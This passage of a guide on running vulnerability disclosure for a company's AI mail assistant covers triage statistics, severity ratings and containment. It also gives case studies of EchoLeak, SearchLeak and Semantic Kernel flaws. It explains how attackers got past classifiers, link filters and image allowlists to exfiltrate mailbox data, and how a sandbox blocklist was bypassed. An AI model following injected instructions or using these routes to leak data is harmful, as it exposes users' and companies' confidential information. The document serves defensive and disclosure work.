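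| We read these but do not pay for them | Offensive or wrong answers that affect only the employee who asked, and ways of making the AI model produce forbidden content. With your permission, we pass these on to the company that supplies the model. |
| Not covered | Systems that belong to our suppliers, and attempts to deceive our staff directly by phone, post or email. |
| Where to test | Only the test mailbox named below, with up to 50 messages a day. Do not send test messages to our staff. |
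| If you see real information | Stop, tell us, and do not share it. Keep only what we need to understand the problem, and delete it when we ask. |

Attackers can learn about the assistant from the statement, and some managers will object to publishing it for that reason. But anyone who emails a large company can already guess that staff use AI to read their mail, and the statement does not name the model, list the approved recipients or describe the filters. Publishing it also makes it harder for the company to ignore a report.

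The line about false information will need some judgement. If a stranger writes that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the assistant tells the employee that the sender claims this, the assistant has worked correctly and the finance staff should handle the attempted fraud. If the assistant's summary presents the new account as fact, the assistant has misled the employee, and the report should go to the response lead.

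## Triage: reproducing a report, rating it and finding its owner

The cleaning contractor writes to the company's shared mailbox to report that she received the rival's prices when she had only asked the facilities department how her quote compared with others. The response lead has to find out whether the assistant really sent the prices, how serious that is, and who can fix it.

In *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, Ken Munro (2026) lists researchers' complaints about this stage: organisations do not acknowledge reports, lack the skill to judge them, accept them and then do nothing, or threaten legal action. The response lead can avoid most of these problems by acknowledging the report, capturing the evidence, reproducing the attack, rating it, assigning it and replying, in that order.

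### Acknowledging the report and capturing the evidence

The acknowledgement includes a reference number, the name of the person handling the contractor's report, and a question about whether she has told anyone else. It should not include guesses about the cause. The response lead then searches the outgoing mail log to check whether the assistant is still sending out prices. If it is, the operations lead has to switch off the sending tool before anyone investigates further.

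Next, the response team saves four things:

- the contractor's original message as a file, because copying the text by hand can lose hidden words and formatting,
- the model version, the standing instructions, the settings and the connected tools at the time,
- the whole session, including the employee's request, the other messages and files that the model read, and every tool call,
- the result, meaning what left the company and who received it.

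tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a blog post on designing such programmes, asks reporters to supply most of this themselves, along with a success rate over at least 20 tries. That is reasonable for a researcher who tests a public product. The contractor cannot see the assistant's settings, so the company has to find them in its own logs. It should do so on the first day, before the logs expire or somebody changes the model.

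Daniel Stenberg (2026), lead developer of the free data-transfer tool curl, asks for even more in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*. He wants a short opening paragraph written by a person, a script that triggers the flaw, the affected version and, ideally, a patch. These demands are fair because anyone can download curl and run it. If the company asked the same of the contractor, she would probably give up.

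### Reproducing the attack

If the mail log holds a message to the contractor with the prices in it, the leak happened, and her report is valid even if nobody can reproduce the leak. The team still tries, because the engineers need a way to trigger the leak before they can tell whether a repair works. How often the attempts succeed also shows how urgent the repair is.

The team restores the captured session on the test copy, with invented contracts in place of the real ones, and runs it repeatedly. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts an agent hijack only if the behaviour is reproducible "at least 50% of the time". OpenAI does not specify the number of trials in its announcement, though that number greatly affects whether a hijack qualifies.

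Suppose the team runs ten trials and passes any attack that works in at least five. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. The chance of a pass is the sum of these chances for k from 5 to 10.

| True success rate | Chance of passing, with five successes needed in ten trials | Expected successes in 1,000 mailboxes |
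| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Under 0.1% | 20 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 100 |
| 40% | 37% | 400 |
| 60% | 83% | 600 |
| 80% | 99% | 800 |

If an attack must work in at least five of ten trials to pass, one that works 40% of the time will pass about 37% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time will fail about 17% of the time. A researcher who runs three batches of ten and submits the best one raises the 40% attack's chance of passing to about 75%. With 100 trials and a pass mark of 50, the test would give the wrong result for either attack no more than about 3% of the time.

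Running more trials makes the test more accurate, but 50% is still a poor dividing line between dangerous and harmless attacks. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time almost never passes, yet an attacker who emails it to 1,000 employees can expect about 100 successes if all of them ask the assistant to read their mail. Reaching just 22 of them this way gives a 90% chance of at least one success. tianpan.co also objects to a 50% requirement, saying it would exclude most real findings, but offers no data. Its example is an attack with an 8% success rate on an agent that makes a million tool calls a day. It says this would cause 80,000 unauthorised transfers, which is true only if every call involves an attack. The danger depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, which for email is a large number.

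OpenAI's threshold is a sensible way to decide what to pay for, because staff need to close weak reports quickly and a researcher whose attack works 10% of the time may be able to improve it. Using the same threshold to decide which attacks to fix would be dangerous. The company can avoid this by keeping the two decisions separate. It pays for a valid string from an invented contract, even if the attack worked only once, and it prioritises fixes by the harm an attack could do.

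To reproduce a report, a script could run the attack 30 times. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If every run fails and the reported harm is serious, the script would continue to 150 runs in total, which gives about a 95% chance of catching an attack that works 2% of the time.

A large gap between the reporter's success rate and the team's usually means something in the set-up differs. tianpan.co gives the example of a researcher who reports 12 successes in 50 tries, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 14% to 37%. Even at 14%, the team would have only about a 0.05% chance of seeing no successes in 50 tries. The provider may have updated the model, or another message in the original inbox may have made the attack easier. The team should check for these differences before it suspects the reporter of inventing the result.

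Researchers sometimes also repeat an attack to check that its output is genuine. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried to extract the hidden standing instructions of 1,200 public applications. A model can make up plausible instructions, so where the developer could not confirm a leak, the researchers counted it only if text with the same meaning came back in at least seven of ten tries and two reviewers agreed. This is a good check because invented text would probably vary, but it is a poor measure of the danger, since an attacker needs the real text only once.

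### Microsoft's severity table

After reproducing an attack, the team has to decide how serious it is. Microsoft publishes the guidelines its response staff use for AI systems. In June 2026, they treated prompt injection as follows.

| What the attacker can do | Microsoft's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, with no interaction from the user | Critical |
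| Do the same, but only if the user clicks at least once | Important |
| Change the model's output and nothing more | No severity rating; Microsoft assesses it as a content issue |
| Extract the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

Staff also consider how easy the attack is. For content issues, such as hate speech or false information about elections, they decide only whether the problem is in scope for investigation.

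The last two rows of the table have changed since the first version. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced that version, listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability and based its severity on how confidential the prompt was. Microsoft also rated a manipulated answer as more severe if other users saw it or if it affected decisions about them. If only the attacker saw the answer, the report was out of scope.

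The change to manipulated answers affects the mail assistant because testers got it to leave messages out of its summaries. Under the first version, Microsoft would probably have treated this as a security flaw, since the victim reads the summary. Now it would be a content issue, and the nearest category, content meant to deceive the public, hardly fits an omitted message about a contract deadline. The company should instead rate a false summary by what the employee is likely to do after reading it.

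The company also has to decide what counts as user interaction. The attack on the accounts department began when an employee asked for a summary, which is ordinary use, and she had no chance to notice anything wrong. Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack, although it too needed the user to ask Copilot a question. The company's guidelines should therefore say that asking the assistant to do its normal job does not count as user interaction.

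### Vendors that rate prompt leakage differently

Some other vendors disagree with Microsoft about system prompts. Yang and colleagues found leaks in 81% to 93.5% of the applications they tried on each of six platforms, and reported them to the platforms' operators. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent acknowledged the reports but gave no formal rating.

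Customers write many of the prompts on these platforms, and a rival who obtains one can copy the application. This may explain the disagreement, though the same is true of OpenAI's and Quora's platforms. The contents of a prompt are a better guide to severity than the leak itself. About 1.6% of the leaking applications exposed secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to access other services. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt.

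The response lead should read the leaked text and base the rating on the most damaging thing in it. The mail assistant's standing instructions contain no keys or names, so leaking them would not need a security rating. If a key did leak, the report would need a rating, and the engineers would have to replace the key and keep the new one out of the prompt.

### Where CVSS fits badly

Many companies rate ordinary flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. The person scoring the flaw answers set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to act, and how badly the flaw affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system.

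CVSS works well when a prompt injection exploits an ordinary programming error. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed that Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, passed attacker-controlled text to a function that runs text as code. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* gives the flaw's CVSS score as 9.8. An attacker could start a program on the machine running the agent by planting a single document where the agent would retrieve it.

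CVSS fits less well when the model itself is the weak point. It does not measure how often an attack works, so an attack that succeeds 2% of the time can get the same score as one that succeeds 80% of the time. The base score also reflects little about a particular company's agent. As ai-era.pages.dev's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* points out, CVSS treats a flaw as a fixed property of code, while the severity of an AI flaw depends on what the agent is allowed to do and how independently it acts. Organisations can adjust CVSS scores for their own circumstances, but somebody has to do this for every system.

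OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing AIVSS as an extension of CVSS for agents. Version 0.8, from March 2026, adds factors such as the agent's autonomy and the range of its tools. OWASP intends the scores to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. They could help a company compare dozens of agents, but for one mail assistant, the COO would learn more from "a supplier can obtain a rival's prices" than from a score of 8.7.

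The curl developers don't publish CVSS scores, because Stenberg does not think they can score flaws well. They use four severity levels and often look at how they rated recent flaws. A company can also refer to its earlier ratings if it keeps a list of past reports with the rating and the reason for each.

### Rating three reports on the mail assistant

Suppose three reports arrive in the first month after launch.

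The first report is the contractor's. The mail log shows that a facilities clerk confirmed the assistant's reply to her without noticing that the prices in it were invented. On the test copy, the assistant drafts a reply with invented prices in 9 of 30 runs of her message. She planted no instruction, but a competitor could ask the same question on purpose.

A researcher using the test mailbox sends the second report. In 3 of 30 runs, her message makes the assistant send a colleague a false notice about a supplier's new bank account. No click is needed because messages to colleagues are exempt from confirmation for the first six weeks.

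The third report comes from an employee who found a wording that gets the assistant to write threats. It works nearly every time, but he typed it himself and nobody else saw the result.

| Report | Under Microsoft's guidelines | Company's rating | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's prices sent to the contractor | Important, because the clerk clicked to confirm | Critical | Security, with product engineers for the repair |
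| False notice about a bank account | Critical, because it needs no click | Important | Product |
| Threats written on request | Content issue | No security rating | Model supplier, with a copy to safety staff |

The company ranks the first two in the opposite order to Microsoft. The contractor has real prices, which the clerk's click did not protect, but a false notice is unlikely to cost the company money because finance staff confirm every change of bank details by telephone. Microsoft has to rate flaws without seeing its customers' safeguards, whereas the company knows its own. It should record which safeguard justified a lower rating, because the rating has to change if that safeguard ends.

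The response lead should not close the researcher's report as already known, even though the COO accepted the risk of false messages to colleagues when he approved the launch. Stenberg often rejects reports of behaviour that curl's documentation describes, but curl's users can read that documentation, and the researcher could not have seen the company's decision record. Her report also adds something new. The testers measured how often many different texts in a fixed set worked, whereas she has a single text that works about 10% of the time and that an attacker could send to everyone. The COO should see her result and decide whether he still accepts the risk. The product manager can also remove most of the risk by ending the exemption early.

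### Sending each report to someone who can act

When OpenAI moves a report between its safety and security programmes, it considers the report's scope and who owns the problem. A smaller company can use a simpler rule and send each report to whoever can make the fix.

- Security leads when data has left the company or somebody has gained access, and keeps the lead until the leak has stopped.
- The product team takes any report whose repair is a change to a permission, a tool or the standing instructions.
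- Safety staff take harmful content. The company has no AI safety team, so its compliance officer does this, and checks whether anyone else received the threats.
- The model supplier gets a report if the same text works on the rented model alone, without the company's instructions or tools.

An engineer can check in a few minutes whether a report belongs with the model supplier by running the reported text against the bare model. A supplier may take months to act, or decline, as the framework vendors did with Shaikh and Montaruli's findings. The company therefore still has to protect its own assistant, and the response lead keeps the report open after forwarding it.

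Finding the right recipient for a report is harder in large organisations. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, held an online forum on AI-assisted discovery in July 2026. A speaker from the chip company Nvidia said it was difficult to identify the right product or engineering team when many reports arrived, and a speaker from the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects, where nobody may be responsible (CVE Program, 2026). A company can solve much of this problem for its own systems by keeping an inventory that names an owner for every AI system.

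The reply to the reporter should state what the team measured, the rating and the reason for it, and which team has the report. "We could not make this happen in 150 attempts" is more honest than "invalid" and gives the reporter a chance to supply a missing detail. The curl developers reopen an assessment if someone argues convincingly against it, and the response lead should offer to do the same.

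### The flood of AI-written reports

This work takes hours for each report, while AI tools can write reports in minutes. Stenberg's project, curl, has published figures on the effect. It opened its bug bounty in April 2019, and Stenberg credits the programme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000 in rewards. At first more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025.

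Some of the false reports were elaborate. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of a web protocol and included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function named in the report did not exist and the output was fake, according to a talk by Stenberg recounted in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

Before closing the bounty, Stenberg tried milder remedies. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 he stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub lacked features his team needed, such as private comments and a way to publish rejected reports, and in March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

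The false reports then mostly disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the confirmed share back at 15% to 16% in April, with reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Soon curl was receiving more than one a day. Better AI tools, rather than the end of payment, probably explain much of the improvement in quality, because developers of many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Money doesn't fully explain the earlier surge either, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports.

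The CVE Program's forum, which had more than 700 registrants from 70 countries, suggests that the problem is wider, although people with heavy workloads were probably more likely to attend. Some participants described a tenfold increase in reports, and the organisers called triage the main bottleneck in their summary. Fewer reports are obvious rubbish, but incorrect ones now look as professional as correct ones, so staff have to check more of them properly. One speaker, Jerry Gamblin, argued against panic because only a small share of published vulnerabilities needs urgent action.

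AI tools are worst at judging how serious a flaw is. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl developers 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports were useful, but only 11% described real vulnerabilities.

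### Remedies that keep the good reports

Munro suggests excluding findings made with AI, or at least requiring reporters to combine similar ones. Excluding them would now rule out almost every report. Stenberg says AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months. One of those reports described one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which an Anthropic employee had found with the scanning service.

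Closing the channel for a while is another option. The curl developers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes the relief as almost immediate. The pause was risky because the CVE Program's rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case arose. The backlog he feared did not arrive either. In his weekly email of 8 August, Stenberg counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. He does not yet know whether attackers benefited from the break. The company should not do this for the mail assistant, because a contractor who found prices leaking during the closure would have no way to report it.

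Since 26 October, the curl developers have also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Public reporting would be riskier for prompt injection, because a report would contain a working attack and the company might need weeks to redesign the assistant.

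These remedies suit the company better:

- Ordinary code checks the string that researchers must send to claim the reward, so false claims never reach a person.
- The response team groups reports by entry point and result. A hundred rewordings of one message that reach the same tool are one finding. Munro makes a similar point about web flaws, where a thousand identical reports could cost half a million dollars and a single $10,000 payment for the underlying cause would be more useful.
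- Each research account may have only a few reports open at a time. Stenberg wanted such limits from his reporting system.
- A researcher who thinks the first reader has misjudged a report can write directly to the response lead. Munro finds that junior staff at bounty platforms do not always recognise a severe flaw.

An AI model can help sort the queue if it has few permissions. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are building a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, then writes a summary for a person to confirm. A speaker at the CVE Program's forum advised against asking a model for a severity score, which tends to be too high. Models do better when they answer each CVSS question separately using written criteria.

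The same speaker warned that a report can manipulate the model that reads it, and the company's incoming reports often contain working attacks. The sorting model should therefore have no tools and only choose a label from a fixed list. A person should read every report of a leak of real information, whatever label the model gives it.

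## Fixing, containing and publishing a reported prompt injection

In 9 of 30 runs on the test copy, the cleaning contractor's message made the assistant reveal the invented prices stored there, so the next supplier who asks the same question has a fair chance of receiving a rival's quote. The company has to contain the problem by stopping these leaks today, though repairing the assistant may take weeks. Containment can be crude and temporarily remove a useful feature, but a repair has to withstand new kinds of message and keep the assistant useful.

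### Containment in the first hours

The operations lead can switch off the sending tool without asking anyone. The decision record also lists a single confirmed leak as grounds for stopping, so the assistant stays off for all 40 pilot users until the COO approves it again. He could approve a reduced version that summarises mail but can't send it, which most of the 40 would probably prefer to waiting.

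| Measure | Time needed | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off the sending tool | Minutes | All mail from the assistant | Misleading summaries |
| Block a route for data, by having the mail server refuse the assistant's messages to outside addresses | Under an hour | Leaks by email | False messages to colleagues |
| Narrow access, by removing the folder of supplier quotes from the assistant's search | A few hours | Leaks of quotes | Leaks of other files |

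Security staff should also remove every copy of the attacker's text, including forwarded emails and any notes the assistant keeps between sessions. The contractor planted no instruction, but a real attacker's email would still be in the mailbox when the sending tool was turned back on, and the assistant would read it again for its next summary. If the assistant could read access keys, the company should replace them, since an attacker may already have copied them.

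Customers can sometimes contain a supplier's flaw in the same way. When Microsoft (2026) listed CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in its agent framework Semantic Kernel, it suggested that anyone who could not update at once keep one storage component out of live systems as a workaround.

A containment measure needs an owner and an end date, like any other exception. Without them, it either becomes permanent because nobody returns to the problem, or is lifted when a manager asks for the feature back. The head of security should agree before anyone lifts it.

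### Why blocking the reported wording is not a repair

An engineer could probably write, within a few hours, a filter that rejects the contractor's message, but a supplier who asked "are we still the cheapest?" would get past it the same day.

Lists of forbidden words fail even in programming languages, which are far more regular than English. In a post from May, Microsoft (2026) describes an agent built with Semantic Kernel to find hotels. When a user names a city, the model passes the name to a search tool, which inserts it into a line of code and runs the line. An attacker who controls the name can therefore add their own code.

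The framework's developers had foreseen this. They accepted only a single expression, checked it against a list of dangerous names, and ran it with Python's built-in functions removed. Microsoft's researchers wrote an expression of the permitted kind that used dangerous names missing from the list and reached the operating system through an object that Python always provides.

The repair mostly relies on an allowlist instead of blocking dangerous names. The code now accepts only listed operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and only listed functions. An attacker who finds a new dangerous name still has to build the attack from the few operations the list allows.

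Nobody can list all the harmless English sentences, so the mail assistant's engineers cannot do the same to incoming mail. They have four other places to work:

- Permissions limit what the assistant can do, whatever it has read. Microsoft repaired another Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, mainly by taking a file-copying function away from the model.
- Output handling controls what happens to the assistant's answer, for example by showing it only as plain text.
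- Filters look for attacks in incoming text or for secrets in outgoing messages, and are useful while the engineers work on something better.
- Retraining is up to the model provider, and the company can check the result only by running its own attacks again.

The contractor's leak needs a change of permissions. When an employee asks for a reply to a supplier, ordinary code could open a fresh session that can read only that supplier's folder and correspondence. That session cannot read the rival's prices, however the question is worded. An employee can still compare quotes in a session that has no sending tool. A quote saved in the wrong folder could still leak, so staff will have to tidy the folders first.

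The flaw behind the researcher's false notice about a bank account is simpler to fix, because the company can end the exemption that lets the assistant write to colleagues without confirmation.

### Variants and a permanent test

Resending the contractor's message proves little because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next day, as Microsoft notes in its incident response guidance.

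Repeating the attack more times after a repair makes a weak repair easier to detect. The researcher's bank notice succeeded in 3 of 30 runs, or 10%. If a weak repair halved that rate, the attack would fail in all 30 new runs about 21% of the time, and the team would wrongly conclude that it no longer worked. With 100 runs, that would happen only 0.6% of the time.

Running the same message repeatedly does not show how the assistant handles a different one, so the testers should write variants that keep the attacker's goal and change one feature at a time, such as the wording, the language, the file the attacker wants, or the entry point. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

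| Repair | Contractor's message, 100 runs | 50 rewordings, once each | 50 variants in attachments, once each | Ordinary tasks completed, of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 leaks | 14 | 16 | 171 |
| Filter for the reported wording | 0 | 12 | 16 | 170 |
| Standing instruction not to reveal prices | 4 | 5 | 9 | 166 |
| Separate session for each supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 163 |

The filter and the separate sessions did equally well against the contractor's message, but the filter did worse against the variants. Eight more ordinary tasks failed with separate sessions than with no change, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

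The message and its variants then become a permanent part of the attack set, even after the repair succeeds. The testers should keep about half of the variants secret from the engineers.

The company should also decide in advance what each test failure means. Code now keeps one supplier's prices out of mail to another, so a single leak in this test means the code is broken and the release should stop. No repair will eliminate misleading summaries, so that test can only record their rate and raise an alarm when it climbs.

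### Searching for earlier victims

Repairing the flaw does not help a supplier whose prices leaked three weeks earlier. Microsoft advises Semantic Kernel customers to search for signs of an attack during their vulnerable window, from the day they installed a flawed version to the day they installed the repaired one. The mail assistant's window runs from its launch until the operations lead switched off the sending tool.

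In March, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook on prompt abuse, its term for inputs crafted to push an AI system beyond its intended limits. The playbook has five steps, each of which needs its own records.

| Step | Records in Microsoft's playbook | Equivalent for the mail assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain visibility | AI applications in use, including unapproved ones, and the sensitive files they touch | The inventory |
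| Monitor prompt activity | Interactions with sensitive data and unusual behaviour by AI tools | The text that the model read and every tool call |
| Secure access | Rules on which tools and devices can reach internal resources | Permission records, with the dates of changes |
| Investigate and respond | Prompts and opened documents, matched with outside web addresses | Tool calls, matched with the outgoing mail log |
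| Continuous oversight | An up-to-date list of approved tools and wider monitoring | The weekly sample of attacks |

Microsoft's worked example shows why the text that the model read is worth keeping. A finance analyst opens a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. An attacker has added an instruction to the end of the link, after a "#" sign, telling the tool to make the summary highly negative. The tool passes the whole link to the model, but browsers do not send the part after the "#" to the website, so the site's logs would show an ordinary visit with no trace of the instruction.

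The example is invented, every product in the playbook is Microsoft's, and the stated outcomes assume that these products catch the attack. A company can still follow the five steps with other software.

Microsoft followed it with a longer playbook for investigators, which TechInformed dates to 9 June. Microsoft recommends establishing first who used the AI system and when, then what it opened, and only then looking at warnings from detectors. This order makes sense because an investigator who started from the warnings would find only the attacks that a detector had recognised. Microsoft's records are built around identity, time and resource, so they could show that the assistant opened a rival's quote but might not show which sentence led it there. The company therefore needs the text as well.

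If 40 employees each send five outside messages a day through the mail assistant, a search covering 20 working days starts with 4,000 messages. A script could list those whose session also opened a file belonging to a different supplier. If that leaves 80, a member of the security team can read them in a day.

The search fails if the logs no longer exist. The searches that Microsoft published for Semantic Kernel look for agents that start command shells or download tools, but as written they cover only the previous 30 days. Microsoft listed CVE-2026-26030 on 10 March and published the searches on 7 May. A company that updated promptly in March and ran them unchanged in May would have examined only weeks after it had fixed the flaw. They also identify agents partly by the words "Semantic Kernel" in a file path or command, so they would probably miss an agent installed under another name.

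The company should keep the mail assistant's logs for at least the length of the three-month approval, plus the time a report might take to arrive. Because the logs contain private mail, the company has reason to restrict who can read them. If logs for part of that period are missing, the company should tell those affected that it does not know what happened then, because "We found no evidence of misuse" would be true but misleading.

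### Four flaws from report to publication

Microsoft products supply the best-documented cases, partly because Microsoft publishes records for them.

| Flaw | Reported | Public record | Technical details | Severity label and CVSS score | What customers had to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | January 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Critical, 9.3 | Nothing |
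| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Date not given | 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Critical, 6.5 | Nothing |
| Semantic Kernel file copying, CVE-2026-25592 | Date not given | 6 February 2026 | 7 May 2026 | Critical, 10 | Update to .NET version 1.71.0 |
| Semantic Kernel search, CVE-2026-26030 | Date not given | 10 March 2026 | 7 May 2026 | Important, 9.9 | Update to Python version 1.39.4 |

Microsoft had protections against attacks like EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral describe how Aim Security got past each in turn. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, so Aim worded its email as an ordinary business request to the human reader. Copilot removed links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation. The user's software loaded images automatically but refused those from unknown sites, so Aim sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list,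 which fetched the attacker's address.

Microsoft began fixing EchoLeak in April 2025 and finished in May, about four months after the report. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity score as 9.3. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

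**SearchLeak.** A year later, the security company Varonis stole data from Copilot by a similar route. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three linked weaknesses in Copilot's enterprise search:

1. The search page accepted a query inside its own web address and treated it as the user's request. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft page. When the victim clicked, Copilot searched the mailbox and put an email's title into the address of an image.
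2. Copilot was supposed to make such images harmless by displaying them as plain code. It did this only after finishing the answer, and the browser had already requested the image while the answer was appearing.
3. The browser refused images from unknown sites but accepted Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address from its own servers and delivered the title. In the demonstration, the title contained a security code.

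Both attacks ended with an image request to an approved Microsoft service that would fetch any address it was given. A regression test based on EchoLeak that checked only for links through Teams would have missed SearchLeak. A broader test, checking that no answer triggers a web request containing mailbox data, might have caught it. Varonis advises companies to treat every approved site that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for leaking data, and to clean AI output as it appears on the screen.

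SearchLeak's severity score depended on whether the attack was thought to need user interaction. Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim has to click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that no interaction was needed. Microsoft still labelled the flaw Critical, although its own guidelines for AI systems would suggest Important for an attack that needs a click.

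Microsoft researchers found both Semantic Kernel flaws. In the file-copying flaw, agents could run code in an isolated sandbox, and a helper function copied files from there to the computer that ran the agent. A developer had accidentally marked that function as one the model could call. An injected prompt could make the model write a harmful program in the sandbox and copy it to the folder whose programs Windows starts at sign-in. The CVE Program's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) gives this flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

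Microsoft removed the marking, so the model could no longer call the function. It also added a check on the destination folder for developers who call the function from their own code. Another function, which copies files the other way, could have copied private keys into the sandbox. Microsoft describes its protections for that function as opt-in, so developers presumably have to switch them on.

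JDP Security (2026), a small research site, claims that the repair is incomplete, reports six ways around it, and says that Microsoft made undocumented changes. The site tested versions 1.47.0 to 1.48.0. If these are versions of the .NET kit, they came before the repaired version, 1.71.0, so the tests may not have involved the repair. If they are versions of the Python kit, which is numbered separately, the tests covered different software from that in the CVE record. Someone needs to repeat the tests on the repaired version to check the claim.

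The search flaw shows that an accurate record can still mislead. Microsoft's March record described an attacker sending a crafted filter to an application that lets users submit filters, and did not mention prompt injection. A company whose agent accepted only plain questions could reasonably have decided that the agent was safe. Two months later, the post about the hotel agent showed that a prompt was enough to exploit the flaw, because the framework built the filter around a value that the model supplied.

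### When an injection gets a CVE identifier

CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers. Microsoft assigned the one for SearchLeak, and GitHub assigned both for Semantic Kernel. An authority needs a specific flaw in a specific product, and all four cases had one, such as a filter that missed some links or a function that the model should never have been able to call. In its record, Microsoft classified SearchLeak as command injection, a category that long predates language models.

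A weakness such as "this model sometimes follows instructions in email" is much harder to catalogue, because it describes nearly every model, no version is free of it, and each rewording of the attack could get its own identifier. Suppliers are also unlikely to assign an identifier to a flaw they call intended behaviour, which is how several framework vendors described tool poisoning.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a six-month trial in which AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's products, in some cases without the supplier's help. If the supplier is itself a numbering authority, the AI company must leave the assignment to it. Otherwise, the AI company can assign an identifier 72 hours after contacting the supplier, if nobody else has done so. The trial covers flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software,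 so it would not settle when a prompt injection should get an identifier.

The flaw in the mail assistant should not get a CVE identifier, because nobody outside the company runs the assistant. Only the rival whose prices leaked and the employees who use the assistant need to know, and the company can write to them. If the engineers traced the leak to the agent framework, other companies using the framework would have the same flaw, and the company should ask the framework's maintainers to request an identifier.

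### What customers of a hosted service gain

A hosted service runs on the supplier's computers, so customers have nothing to install. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) tags SearchLeak as "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft explains in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) that it has already fully mitigated the flaw and that the identifier exists "to provide further transparency".

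A customer's COO who accepted the risk of an AI assistant learns from such a notice that the risk was real, and the security team has a reason to search its logs. The identifier also lets readers match the notice to the finder's article, which may use another name for the flaw. A list of identifiers built up over several years helps a buyer judge how a product fails, though a short list may only mean that the supplier publishes little.

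The SearchLeak notice alone would not have helped the security team much. It omits the dates the flaw appeared and was repaired, so customers cannot work out when they were vulnerable. Microsoft described the flaw in one general sentence, under the same title as its notice for a different flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Eleven days after the SearchLeak notice, Varonis told security teams to look for links to Copilot's search page with long encoded queries that contain web code or instructions about images.

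Microsoft recorded no exploitation of SearchLeak and reported no exploitation of EchoLeak. Customers cannot verify this, because only the supplier can search the logs of the whole service.

### Vendors that pay and publish nothing

Some researchers complain that AI companies pay for reports of injections and fix the problem without telling customers. In the clearest case, researchers hijacked agents on GitHub to steal access keys. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all paid, but the researchers objected that none had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory.

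Anthropic's documentation for its GitHub security reviewer warns that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should be used only to review code from trusted contributors. A customer who set the tool up last year and has no reason to reread the documentation will not see the warning.

OpenAI used to argue that AI problems were not standalone vulnerabilities that it could fix directly, which is in effect a reason not to publish an entry for them. The argument is fair for a model's general tendency to follow planted text, but not for a tool that gives its access keys to an outsider, because the developer can remove the tool's access to them.

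Microsoft's Copilot records are the best answer any of these companies has given, because Microsoft published them even though customers didn't need to do anything. But Microsoft was also one of the three companies the researchers criticised.

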